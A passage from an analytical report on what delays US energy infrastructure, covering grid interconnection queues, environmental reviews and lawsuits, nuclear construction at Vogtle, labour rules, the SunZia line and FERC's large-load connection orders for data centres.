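When queues are long and joining them is cheap, developers apply before they are ready to build. For a typical 20-megawatt project in PJM, the deposits for the three studies were $12,000, $10,000 and $50,000, and developers who withdrew got back most of the unspent money. According to Johnston and colleagues, power buyers will sign contracts only a few years before a plant opens, so developers must join the queue before they have a customer. A group of former regulators and economists argued in Utility Dive that first-come, first-served queues also encourage purely speculative requests.

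In the data, developers request a grid connection well before they have any financing, customer or equipment order, so the recorded wait includes months when they couldn't have built anything. A long gap may also follow the grid agreement. Rand and colleagues found that the typical solar project built in California since 2018 took more than four years to start operating after its grid agreement was signed, largely because of procurement, permitting and unfinished transmission lines.

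To correct for early filing, the analyst should measure the delay from the date the project could first have used a grid connection. If a study takes 36 months but the developer had no financing until month 24 and could not have acted on the results before then, the study delayed the project by at most 12 months.

Developers would also behave differently if the queue moved faster. When Johnston and colleagues simulated a 50 per cent increase in the speed of PJM's studies, average waits fell by only 20 per cent, while completed capacity rose by about 30 per cent. About a fifth of the extra capacity came from developers changing their decisions about when to enter, wait or build. Removing a delay from one project's schedule doesn't account for this response, so a national estimate also needs a model of the queue.

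### Sponsors without money or a settled design

A permit application can stay open while its sponsor looks for money or redraws the plans. In the FHWA inquiry, lack of funding or low priority was the main reason for 29 of the 89 slow reviews, about twice as many as local controversy. The field offices that supplied the reasons also oversaw the reviews, so they had some motive to blame others. But according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Issues Report on Infrastructure Development Obstacles*, a Treasury-commissioned study of 40 major infrastructure projects also ranked inadequate funding as the most common obstacle, ahead of regulatory problems. Both studies mainly cover public works that depend on government budgets, so a lack of funding is less likely to explain a slow permit for a data centre with a rich owner.

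Changes to the design have a similar effect. The University of Utah's *Written Responses to Questions for the Record* (2023) list them among the causes of slow federal reviews, along with late funding and approvals from non-federal bodies. The analyst should check the project file for long gaps between documents, unanswered requests for information, and new drafts that follow a change in the plant's size or route, because start and end dates alone don't show these. In testimony to a US House committee, Pleune cited a 2020 White House report which said that the timeline for some reviews "does not represent continuous activity".

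To avoid counting the whole permit period as institutional delay, analysts can divide it into time when the agency was working, time when the agency was waiting for the sponsor, and time when neither was doing anything. A waiver can remove the agency's part, but not delays caused by the sponsor's lack of money. Some cases need judgement. If the agency asked for a new design, or funding lapsed because the review took so long, the extra months count as institutional delay.

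### Designs that avoid review

A rule can also affect a project without visibly delaying it. US grid rules set a simpler process for generators below about 20 megawatts. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from request to agreement was 18 months for projects between 5 and 20 megawatts and around 30 months for larger ones. A developer with room for 25 megawatts might therefore propose 19. Private land mostly falls under state and local law, as Resources for the Future explains in *How Long Does It Take?*, so a developer might also choose a worse private site to avoid a federal review.

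These projects have short timelines, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the rule did not burden them. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA will tax clean energy*, which argues for reform, says that environmental review in general also imposes burdens beyond the delays that make headlines, such as uncertainty for developers.

When a rule leads developers to build smaller projects, there is usually a cluster of projects just below its threshold and a shortage just above it. The median request in Johnston and colleagues' PJM data was for exactly 20 megawatts, which would fit this pattern, but 20 is also a round number that developers might choose anyway. Comparing project sizes before and after the threshold changed, or between regions with different thresholds, would give better evidence. The analyst can also ask engineers what they would have built without the rule and work out a schedule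 for that design. The larger plant may take longer to build than the real one did, in which case a waiver would add megawatts but might not open the plant any sooner.

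## What project records show about reviews, lawsuits and labour rules

Environmental review is the best-measured institutional delay in the United States, but published figures for how long a full review takes range from about two years to more than four. Records of lawsuits are less complete, and studies of labour rules mostly measure costs rather than delays.

### Environmental reviews

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, keeps the longest data series on environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of NEPA review. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements that federal agencies finished in those fifteen years. It measures the time from the notice of intent, which announces the start of a study, to the final statement.

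| Year finished | Median time | Share finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

In August 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* page still listed no newer edition.

*Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) gives an average of more than four years, about twice the 2024 median. Much of the gap comes from a few extremely long reviews. If nine reviews take two years each and a tenth takes fifteen, the median is two years and the average is 3.3. The council's data include 15 statements that took between 13 and 14 years. For 2021 to 2024, the median time from notice to formal decision was 2.5 years, while the average was 3.8. The median is the better guide for one ordinary project,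 but a programme that can't work until all its power lines are approved should plan for the slow cases.

Most federal decisions about energy don't need a full environmental impact statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, analysed about 31,500 energy-related reviews. In 91 per cent of them, the agency used a categorical exclusion, a procedure that takes days or weeks and covers types of action that normally do little harm. Many of those actions were minor, such as research grants, so the figure doesn't mean that 91 per cent of power plants avoid a long review. The median time to a decision was 33 months for low-carbon energy projects that needed a full statement, and 21 months for the solar projects among them.

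Agencies may be able to save time without a waiver by studying a whole region or programme once and then writing shorter "tiered" statements for individual sites. In the same data, tiered statements took a median of 593 days, against 1,087 for standard ones. The samples are small, and the comparison leaves out the time spent on the broader study. Because of that omitted time, the saving is largest where many similar projects can share one study.

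In June 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an environmental assessment, a shorter study for projects with smaller or uncertain effects. Agencies may extend either deadline. The median time had already fallen from 3.6 to 2.5 years by 2021, so the deadlines can't explain most of the improvement.

Evidence on compliance with the deadlines is weak. In a June 2025 letter to Congress, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) listed 153 late assessments, 85 of them from the Army Corps of Engineers, but only two late impact statements. The law was then exactly two years old, so hardly any statement begun under it could have been late. Agencies also submitted the figures voluntarily. The Interior Department, which handles many energy reviews, is not among those reporting missed deadlines, and the letter doesn't show whether it met them all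 or failed to report. The Permitting Council's more recent *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026) counts 27 reviews and authorisations completed in the last three months of 2025, but that count doesn't show how long each took.

### Lawsuits

Opponents of a project often can't sue over its environmental review until the agency has made its decision, so a lawsuit can add delay after the review has officially ended. Estimates of how often they sue differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2019) found that one in 450 NEPA decisions ended up in court. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found lawsuits against 100 of 355 projects, or 28 per cent. The first study counted categorical exclusions, which are very numerous, while the second looked only at large projects with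 a full impact statement. The 28 per cent figure is therefore much more relevant to a scenario about power plants and transmission lines.

Bennon and Wilson took projects whose final environmental impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018, then searched legal databases for each project's name. Litigation rates varied widely by sector.

| Sector | Projects | Share facing a lawsuit | Average review time |
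|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 18 | About half | 2.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Nuclear | 2 | 0% | 6.3 years |

Sectors with quick reviews tended to attract more lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private developers, whose own money is at risk, prefer to finish the review and risk a lawsuit. Public highway agencies can keep revising a study until it looks likely to survive a legal challenge. Rushing a review may also provoke lawsuits. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a federal drive to approve solar and wind projects by the end of 2010, in time for stimulus money. Opponents sued over 13 of the fast-tracked projects, and in the early cases they complained of rushed studies and poor consultation with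 tribes.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours permitting reform, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. It found that agencies won about 80 per cent of them, and that an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. The average includes the months before anyone sued, so it is longer than the time spent in court. It also covers only cases that reached an appeals court, which are likely to be the longest.

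A follow-up, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, added cases from the lower federal courts, bringing the total to more than 1,400. The median project spent 19 months in litigation, and 7 per cent spent more than six years. Courts found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy in 26 per cent of rulings. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), the environmental law scholar Eric Biber objects that many cases never produce a ruling in the database the institute used. Cases that settle quickly are probably among those missing, which would make the typical lawsuit look longer than it is. He also points out that a low success rate doesn't show that the lawsuits were frivolous, since agencies expecting a challenge may have written better reviews.

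Agencies continued to win most appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025. They won 71 per cent outright, according to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, and a higher share after the Supreme Court's Seven County ruling in May told judges to defer to them. Losing doesn't necessarily stop a project. In all three 2025 appeals about what should follow from a faulty review, the judges left the approval or rule in place.

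The length of a lawsuit is therefore a poor measure of the delay it causes, because construction can continue unless a judge orders a halt, a lender refuses to release money or the developer decides to wait. Government surveys from 2001 to 2013, cited by Bennon and Wilson, recorded an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits a year and 32 court orders halting action. Fraas and colleagues found that lawsuits contributed to the cancellation of three renewable projects and significantly delayed six more. Overall, however, the wind and solar projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to develop as the others. Lawsuits could still have slowed them, because the sample is small and opponents may have sued over projects that were otherwise moving quickly.

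As a rough estimate, if 28 per cent of large projects face a lawsuit and each loses the full 19 months, the average delay across all large projects is about five months. Projects that keep building during the case would lower that figure, and the few very long cases would raise it. Either way, the average direct delay is much shorter than the time an impact statement takes.

Lawsuits probably cause most of their delay indirectly, by making reviews longer. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, explains that a duty to "consider" effects has no natural end, because an agency can always study one more alternative or consult one more expert. Judges are hard to predict, so agencies keep adding material in case a court asks for it. Bagley concludes that these defensive measures account for most of the cost of federal permitting, and that time limits alone are unlikely to achieve much.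 He thinks permitting hinders construction substantially but finds no reliable estimate of how much. The effect is hard to estimate because officials might still do much of the same work if Congress repealed the laws, and because no dataset includes projects that developers never proposed. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Review dates alone are not enough to establish which view is right.

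### SunZia

The SunZia transmission line shows how little of a project's history a review statistic can capture. It carries power, mostly from wind, about 550 miles from central New Mexico to Arizona. Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval* traces the first plans to 2006, and the Miami Herald dates the start of development to 2008.

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land on the route, finished its first impact statement in 2013 (BLM, 2023). The Defense Department objected that the line would interfere with testing at White Sands Missile Range. According to Senator Heinrich's office, the department commissioned a classified technical study, which was ready in March 2014. The solution was to bury about five miles of the line, which required another environmental assessment. According to WECC, which oversees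 the reliability of the western grid, BLM approved the project in January 2015 and granted a right-of-way in September 2016.

Construction still didn't begin. New Mexico's utility regulators denied state approval in 2018, and military concerns about the route persisted. The developer applied to change the route (Insurance Journal, 2023). The federal Permitting Dashboard lists the application date as December 2020. The land bureau approved the new route in May 2023 and took its final action in June.

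| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to January 2015 | Development, first federal review and dispute with the military | About 7 years |
| January 2015 to September 2016 | From federal approval to right-of-way | 20 months |
| September 2016 to December 2020 | Federal right-of-way in hand, but no construction | 4 years and 3 months |
| December 2020 to June 2023 | Application, review and approval of the new route | 2 years and 6 months |
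| June to September 2023 | From final federal action to groundbreaking | Under 3 months |
| September 2023 to early 2026 | Construction and testing | About 2 years and 6 months |

Construction and testing took about a seventh of the eighteen years. The second review, which would count as quick in national statistics, took less than two years from notice to decision, as the Department of the Interior (2023) noted.

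A waiver could not have saved the other fifteen years. If the 2016 right-of-way had settled everything, construction could have started up to seven years earlier, but only with customers and financing already in place. Exempting the line from NEPA would not have overruled New Mexico's regulators. The dispute with the military was also a real conflict over how to use the land and the airspace above it. A government could have quickly settled it in SunZia's favour, but this would have hindered missile testing somewhat.

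In January 2024 the Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups sued over SunZia's route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. A judge refused to halt the work, and an appeals court revived the case in May 2025, when the line was nearly complete. A database of lawsuits would record well over a year of litigation, even though crews kept building throughout.

### Nuclear construction

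Institutional delay is hardest to separate from physical delay at nuclear plants, because safety regulation affects almost every part of construction. The two newest American reactors are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected Unit 3 to start operating in 2016, but it entered service in July 2023, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

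Licensing took almost four years. The seven-year overrun came afterwards, so a faster licence would have brought the whole schedule forward without shortening construction. The US Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff: Advanced Nuclear* (2024) attributes the overrun to an unfinished design, an inexperienced workforce and an immature supply chain, among other causes. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections late or with faults. Westinghouse, which designed the reactor and was responsible for building it, went bankrupt in March 2017, and the owners had to reorganise the project around a new contractor.

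Regulation caused some delay during construction, usually in combination with mistakes on the site. In 2012 inspectors found that steel reinforcement for Unit 3's foundation didn't match the approved design. The owners needed a licence amendment, and crews could not pour the base until March 2013. In 2021 inspectors found safety cables installed too close together, which meant more rework. The foundation delay would have been shorter if the regulator had allowed small departures from the design without an amendment, and it would not have happened if the builders had followed the design. The cable rule is a hazard rule because it guards against a fire or fault disabling two safety systems at once.

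*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, *Joule*, 2020) breaks down the cost of American reactors using itemised data covering five decades. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase in construction costs came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that rise. In recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

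To see how such a calculation works, consider the hours needed to build a containment shell:

total hours = tonnes of material × hours per tonne

Suppose a new safety rule requires 20 per cent more material, while poor planning doubles the hours per tonne. Total hours rise to 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 times the original. Dropping the rule would save 40 per cent of the original hours if the planning stayed poor, but only 20 per cent if somebody had already fixed it. As with the turbine and grid study in the earlier example, the share of the increase attributed to each cause depends on which one is removed first, so Eash-Gates and colleagues use a formula that divides the overlap between the causes.

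These results can't be converted directly into months of delay, because a site that needs twice the hours can hire twice the crew, if enough welders exist and can fit into the building. Regulation can also lower measured productivity. A welder gets less done per hour when waiting for an inspector or filling in paperwork, but also when waiting for a missing drawing. No published breakdown separates regulatory from other causes well enough to say what percentage of Vogtle's seven-year delay was regulatory. The sequence of events suggests that the unfinished design and poor site management caused most of the delay, and that strict rules on changes made each design error slower to correct.

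East Asian projects show that a large reactor doesn't need ten years of process time. In Japan, Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa went from the start of construction in late 1992 to commercial operation in late 1996. But the builder was experienced and had a finished design and established suppliers, and those four years don't include planning, site preparation or licensing.

Speed in Asia doesn't show that American regulation is the problem, either. At Sanmen, China built the same Westinghouse design as Vogtle's, under a different regulator and with far more recent construction experience. The first unit still took more than nine years, from April 2009 to September 2018, partly because of coolant pump problems. South Korea, another fast builder, took almost nine years to bring its first reactor in the United Arab Emirates into commercial operation. At home, it had to replace cables at its Shin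 Kori site after investigators discovered falsified safety tests. Under the country test described earlier, much of Vogtle's delay would be attributed to building an unfamiliar design with a new workforce. Repeat projects can reduce that kind of delay by building experience, which a waiver can't provide.

### Labour rules

Labour rules affect who may work on a site, what they earn and when they work. Researchers have studied how these rules affect cost far more than how they affect time.

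A *prevailing wage* law requires contractors on publicly funded projects to pay at least the usual local rate for each trade. In the United States, the Davis-Bacon Act has done this for federal construction since 1931. Estimates of the cost vary. *The Effects of Prevailing Wage Requirements on the Cost of Low-Income Housing* (Dunn, Quigley and Rosenthal, 2005) found that such rules raised the cost of subsidised housing in California by between 9 and 37 per cent. Duncan (2015) found no clear effect on the cost of resurfacing highways in Colorado. Neither result is much evidence about schedules. Higher wages don't slow physical processes such as the setting of concrete, and they may help a remote site fill its vacancies. They could, however, slow a national build-out by making some projects too expensive to start.

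A *project labour agreement* is a contract with unions that sets pay and working conditions for everyone on a project, usually in return for a promise not to strike. A 2022 executive order required one on most federal construction projects worth $35 million or more. An agreement could save time by preventing stoppages or lose it by discouraging bidders. The RAND study *The Effects of Project Labor Agreements on the Production of Affordable Housing* (Ward, 2021) examined a Los Angeles programme that required agreements for projects of 65 homes or more. The requirement raised construction costs by about 14.5 per cent, and an unusual number of developers proposed buildings just below the threshold.

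Licensing rules matter most when a region suddenly needs many more workers. Research on licensing has mostly measured wages and numbers of workers, so a scenario writer can't use it to estimate how many months a data centre would save by hiring electricians licensed in other states.

Limits on working hours affect project schedules most directly. Cities often ban noisy work at night, and unions negotiate extra pay for long weeks. Abolishing these limits would not speed up work in proportion to the added hours, because tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes. The Business Roundtable's *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980) found that after about two months of 60-hour weeks, a crew could finish later than if it had worked 40-hour weeks. The evidence is old and comes largely from one company's projects, but if it is roughly right, a long-term waiver of overtime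 limits could delay a project.

Adding a second crew avoids most of the fatigue. Suppose half of an 18-month build is work that a night shift could share, and the night shift is 80 per cent as productive as the day shift. Those nine months shrink to 9 ÷ 1.8 = 5, so the build takes 14 months. This requires twice as many workers for those tasks, so in a national build-out, saving time on one site may delay another that can't find a crew. Robots would remove the fatigue and the staffing problem, but a ban on night-time noise would still apply.

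### Cost records and what they say about time

Researchers often use rising construction costs as evidence that institutions slow projects down. Brooks and Liscow studied spending on American interstate highways between 1956 and 1993. According to Bennon and Wilson's summary, they found that real spending per mile more than tripled while the prices of materials and labour barely changed. The increase was closely linked to local incomes and house prices after 1970, when residents were gaining more influence over projects. Highways also became more winding and had more structures such as bridges.

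The study supports the idea that "citizen voice" raised costs, but it can't isolate the effect of NEPA because the change coincided with several new environmental laws and a broader shift in politics. It doesn't measure construction time, though it does suggest that institutions can add physical work as well as waiting. If residents win a tunnel instead of the planned surface road, the tunnel takes longer to build, and an analyst who looks only at the finished schedule would class the extra months as process time. A waiver could save those months only if it came before engineers settled the design, and in that case the neighbours would get the surface road.

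Goldwyn, Levy and colleagues (2023), in the final report of New York University's Transit Costs Project, compared urban rail construction in several countries. Labour made up 40 to 60 per cent of direct construction costs in the American Northeast, against 19 to 30 per cent in their cases from Italy, Sweden and Turkey. They attribute much of the difference to overstaffing and low productivity, along with oversized stations and weak management by public agencies. Bigger stations take longer to dig, but a tunnelling crew with twice as many people as it needs may advance as fast as a lean one. Halving that crew would save a lot of money but might not open the line any sooner. In a national build-out, it would also free workers for other tunnels.

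## Grid connection queues

The wait to connect a power plant to the grid includes several kinds of delay. Engineers run simulations, developers wait for one another to decide, companies argue over who pays for new equipment, and crews then build it. Rule changes and better software could each shorten part of the wait, but crews would still have to build substations and other equipment.

### From application to first power

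A developer starts by sending the grid operator a deposit, a computer model of the plant and evidence of control over the site. Most US operators now collect applications into groups and study each group together, so a developer who misses one group has to wait for the next.

For example, Oklo, which designs small nuclear reactors, applied to PJM in April 2026 to connect a 750-megawatt project in Virginia. According to Troutman Energy Report, PJM listed six deficiencies in the application in May and five more possible ones in June, including a report on the plant's computer model that Oklo had not resubmitted. PJM removed the project from the group in August. Oklo complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, but FERC found that Oklo had not shown any breach of PJM's rules. Oklo said that missing the group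 would delay it by at least 18 months (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). This delay would not include any time spent studying its plant.

Once a group is complete, engineers simulate the grid with all the new plants attached to work out which upgrades the plants need. Many operators used to study plants one at a time, in the order developers applied. In July 2023, FERC's Order 2023 pushed operators towards group studies with firmer deadlines, and towards deposits and penalties that discourage developers from applying and then dropping out (S&P Global, 2026).

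Developers still drop out, and the engineers then have to repeat part of the study. Suppose three 100-megawatt plants together need a $60 million line upgrade. Each developer owes $20 million, or $200 per kilowatt of capacity. If one withdraws, the other two may owe $30 million each, or $300 per kilowatt, which may lead another to withdraw. The last developer would then owe the whole $60 million, unless the engineers find that a single plant can connect without the upgrade.

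The figures are invented, but the cost per kilowatt is realistic. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* gives average connection costs of $243 per kilowatt for solar and $218 for onshore wind. Large withdrawals are also common. In spring 2026, developers withdrew 126 projects from one study group at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, after seeing the first results. The projects totaled 28.5 gigawatts, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

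The operator then divides the cost of the upgrades among the remaining projects, and each developer signs an agreement that sets out who builds what, who pays and by when. Some developers contest the terms. In May 2026, FERC rejected a complaint from two solar companies that wanted to leave a PJM study group without paying a penalty. After the agreement, the line owner orders equipment and builds the upgrades, and crews test the connection before the plant supplies power.

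| Step | What takes the time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Waiting for the next group | More frequent groups, automatic checks for missing data |
| Group study | Computing time, plus waiting for staff | Faster software, more engineers |
| Restudy | Waiting for other developers to decide, then more computing time | Early deposits that keep out weak projects |
| Dividing upgrade costs | Bargaining | Fixed connection fees, or charging all grid users |
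| Agreement | Bargaining | Standard contracts |
| Building upgrades | Physical work, plus waiting for equipment | More factories and crews |
| Energising | Physical work | Better preparation, though crews still have to test the live connection |

The engineering work probably takes months, not years. SPP offers 90-day studies to large power users that bring their own generation, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. PJM's new fast track for power plants takes about ten months. These programmes handle few projects at a time, so an operator might not be able to study every applicant that quickly, but they suggest that much of the usual wait comes from the number of applicants and how their decisions affect one another.

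### How many projects get through

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which produces the *Queued Up* survey, published new figures in July 2026. The American Public Power Association reports that the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025. For plants that started operating that year, the median time from request to operation was more than five years. The two medians cover different projects, but up to two years seem to pass after the agreement is signed, and faster studies would not shorten that part of the wait.

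By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 per cent of the capacity they had asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 per cent was operating. The remaining 12 per cent was still unresolved at least five years after the request. More than 40 per cent of projects that sign a connection agreement later withdraw.

The queue is therefore a poor measure of how much power a waiver would release. It held 2,061 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but 536 gigawatts of that capacity already had a signed or draft agreement, so something other than the study was holding many of those projects back. In PJM, projects with about 57 gigawatts have passed their studies and received or signed agreements, according to *US Grid Constraints*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). But since 2020, developers there have abandoned about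 24 gigawatts of projects with fully signed agreements, largely because of permit refusals, late equipment and failed financing.

### Whether reform made the queue faster

Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those finished in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi, which sells queue data and supplies it to the Berkeley laboratory.

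FERC's reform can explain little of that drop. A plant that opened in spring 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in 2021, about two years before Order 2023 and also before PJM's reforms, which FERC accepted in November 2022 (PJM 2025). The new rules could have shortened only the later part of its wait. The drop may also be a short-term fluctuation, since it rests on six months of data. The median for plants finished in 2024 was 55 months (4.6 years), so the latest figure is not unusually low.

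The median time developers spend in the queue before withdrawing has changed more, falling from 40 months in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 21 in the first half of 2026. Interconnection.fyi attributes the drop to Order 2023, saying that studies now identify weak projects sooner, so developers leave earlier. The mass exit from SPP after its first results fits that explanation.

But the median would also have fallen if old projects had run out. Developers withdrew a record 733 gigawatts in 2025, which probably left fewer old projects to withdraw in 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes part of the surge in withdrawals in the second half of 2025 to that year's federal tax law, which cut support for wind and solar. It attributes another part to very large study groups reaching a deadline at SPP and at MISO, the grid operator for much of the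 Midwest.

Administrative changes also affect the figures. In spring 2026 PJM closed its old first-come, first-served queue and told the developers in it to reapply under the new process. The 353 projects that did not move to it count as withdrawals, although PJM had not completed studies that found them unsuitable. California's queue halved from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026, and S&P Global links large falls like this to reforms, pauses in studies and stricter entry rules.

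Developers applied to connect another 224 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the 245 gigawatts they withdrew, so a lack of applicants doesn't explain the year's shorter waits either. Reform has probably helped remove weak projects sooner, but its effect on how long plants take to open won't be clear until the first groups of projects to apply under the new rules start operating. *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FERC approved a faster process for older groups of MISO projects, totalling about 125 gigawatts, which MISO said would otherwise have faced further delay.

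### Why Texas connects plants sooner

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, uses *connect and manage*. Engineers check that a new plant won't damage equipment or destabilise the grid, and the developer pays mainly for the local connection. The plant can connect before the wider grid is able to carry its full output at all times. When lines reach their limits, ERCOT orders some plants to produce less (*curtailment*). Operators elsewhere usually require more upgrades before a plant connects, especially if the developer wants to be paid for having the plant available at times of peak demand.

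A plant that cuts its output when the line is full can connect without waiting for a larger line, the slowest physical step in the project. Suppose a 200-megawatt plant connects to a line that has room for only 120 megawatts in the busiest 10 per cent of hours. If the plant would otherwise run at full power all year, it loses 80 megawatts in those hours, or 4 per cent of its annual output. If it waited three years for a larger line, it would lose three full years of output.

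The advantage of connect and manage shrinks as more plants use it. If a second identical plant connects to the same line, the two have to share 120 megawatts in the busy hours and each loses 7 per cent of its output. The line would probably also be full more often. Connect and manage therefore helps the first few plants in an area more than later ones, and a large build-out would still need new lines.

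The approach changes who bears several risks. Developers and their lenders bear the risk of lost sales, because they can't know how many other plants will connect nearby. Electricity customers pay for most of the later upgrades to the wider grid, even if some of the plants that prompted those upgrades close or never produce much. Customers also bear some risk of shortage, because a connected plant may be unable to deliver power when people need it most. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that planners assessing local reliability in some congested parts of Texas now assume solar farms will contribute nothing.

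It is hard to say how much of Texas's speed comes from this approach. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, by the energy data company Enverus, contrasts Texas with slower regions that lack transmission capacity. But Texas also has little federal land, and most of its grid is outside FERC's control. California uses a different approach but, like Texas, signed agreements for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025.

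A state that copied Texas's grid-connection rules would change who loses money when the grid is full, and it would not be waiving a hazard rule as long as it kept the safety checks.

### Flexible connections for large users

Data centres also need approval to connect to the grid. Utilities generally won't connect a new customer they can't reliably serve, according to the grid consultant Rob Gramlich in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Developers may face a similar choice between waiting years for full service and accepting a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

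Texas has created two options that let more of a data centre operate before the grid has room for all of it. The first lets a data centre connect at full size, but ERCOT can order it to cut back when lines are full, for example from 150 megawatts to 100. This limit loosens as new lines open. The second is for a data centre with its own new power plant, which accepts a permanent cap on what it takes from the grid. A 1,000-megawatt site might never draw more than 100. Neither option speeds up ERCOT's study. FERC has ordered PJM to offer a similar interruptible service while upgrades are under way, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains.

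*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates how much new demand US power systems could take if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed past seasonal peaks. Power systems have to be large enough for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. The study added a constant new load to hourly demand in each of 22 regions, which together account for about 95 per cent of US peak demand. It found room for 76 gigawatts if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly electricity, 98 gigawatts at 0.5 per cent and 126 gigawatts at 1 per cent.

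These figures are an upper limit on what is practical. The study assumes that power plants can meet past peaks again, and it does not model the lines within each region, so a congested line could limit a data centre's supply even when the region has power to spare. The study also uses past demand, so any growth since then, whether from data centres or heat pumps, reduces the spare capacity.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the grid's spare capacity for new users is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027. This estimate and the Duke researchers' could both be right, because SemiAnalysis counts capacity for users who want power at every hour, with a reserve on top, while the Duke researchers count capacity for users willing to switch off. SemiAnalysis agrees that flexibility could free "tens of GWs", but expects commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption.

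Some operators could probably tolerate the interruptions. Giving up 1 per cent of a year's electricity equals a full shutdown of about 88 hours. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta aims for only 99 per cent uptime at many of the AI data centres it builds for itself, and these have no backup generators. That target allows for the same 88 hours of downtime. The comparison isn't exact, because grid emergencies tend to last for hours during a heatwave or cold spell and could affect every data centre in a region at once. Even so, it suggests that the main obstacles for these companies are contracts and rules, not technology.

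### The federal large-load rule

The United States still has no national rule for connecting large power users. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told FERC to consider one for users above 20 megawatts. FERC sought comments on ideas including a 60-day study for users who agree to cut their power use when asked.

On June 18, 2026, FERC took a narrower approach and ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or change them. The orders cover users of at least 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines. FERC found that a connection study for such a user should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Existing studies often take about nine months. FERC left the proposal for a national rule open, mainly so it could later deal with utilities outside those six regions.

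In November 2026, five grid operators proposed changes to how they connect large electricity users (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM, whose proposal is the most ambitious, wants to study power plants and large users together and cut the process from two years to one (PJM, 2026). It asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

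Some of the customers who are supposed to benefit from a combined process doubt that it would work. A data-centre trade group told PJM's board that it could lead to longer delays (Miller, 2026, *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*). A representative of corporate power buyers makes a similar argument in the opinion article *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026). They have some reason to worry. A combined study avoids doing the same work twice, but it also means that a cancelled data centre could force engineers to restudy a power plant.

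FERC's powers are also limited. In October 2026 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, under which new data centres without matching new power plants would have been the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate sales to final customers, which most data centres are. Anyone writing a scenario in which the federal government orders data centres to be connected therefore has to explain what happens to the states' powers.

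### Developers who left the queue

Some data-centre developers have stopped waiting for a grid connection and are building their own power plants on site, an approach known as *behind-the-meter power*. These projects are a natural experiment in what happens when a project avoids the grid queue but still needs equipment, fuel, workers and permits.

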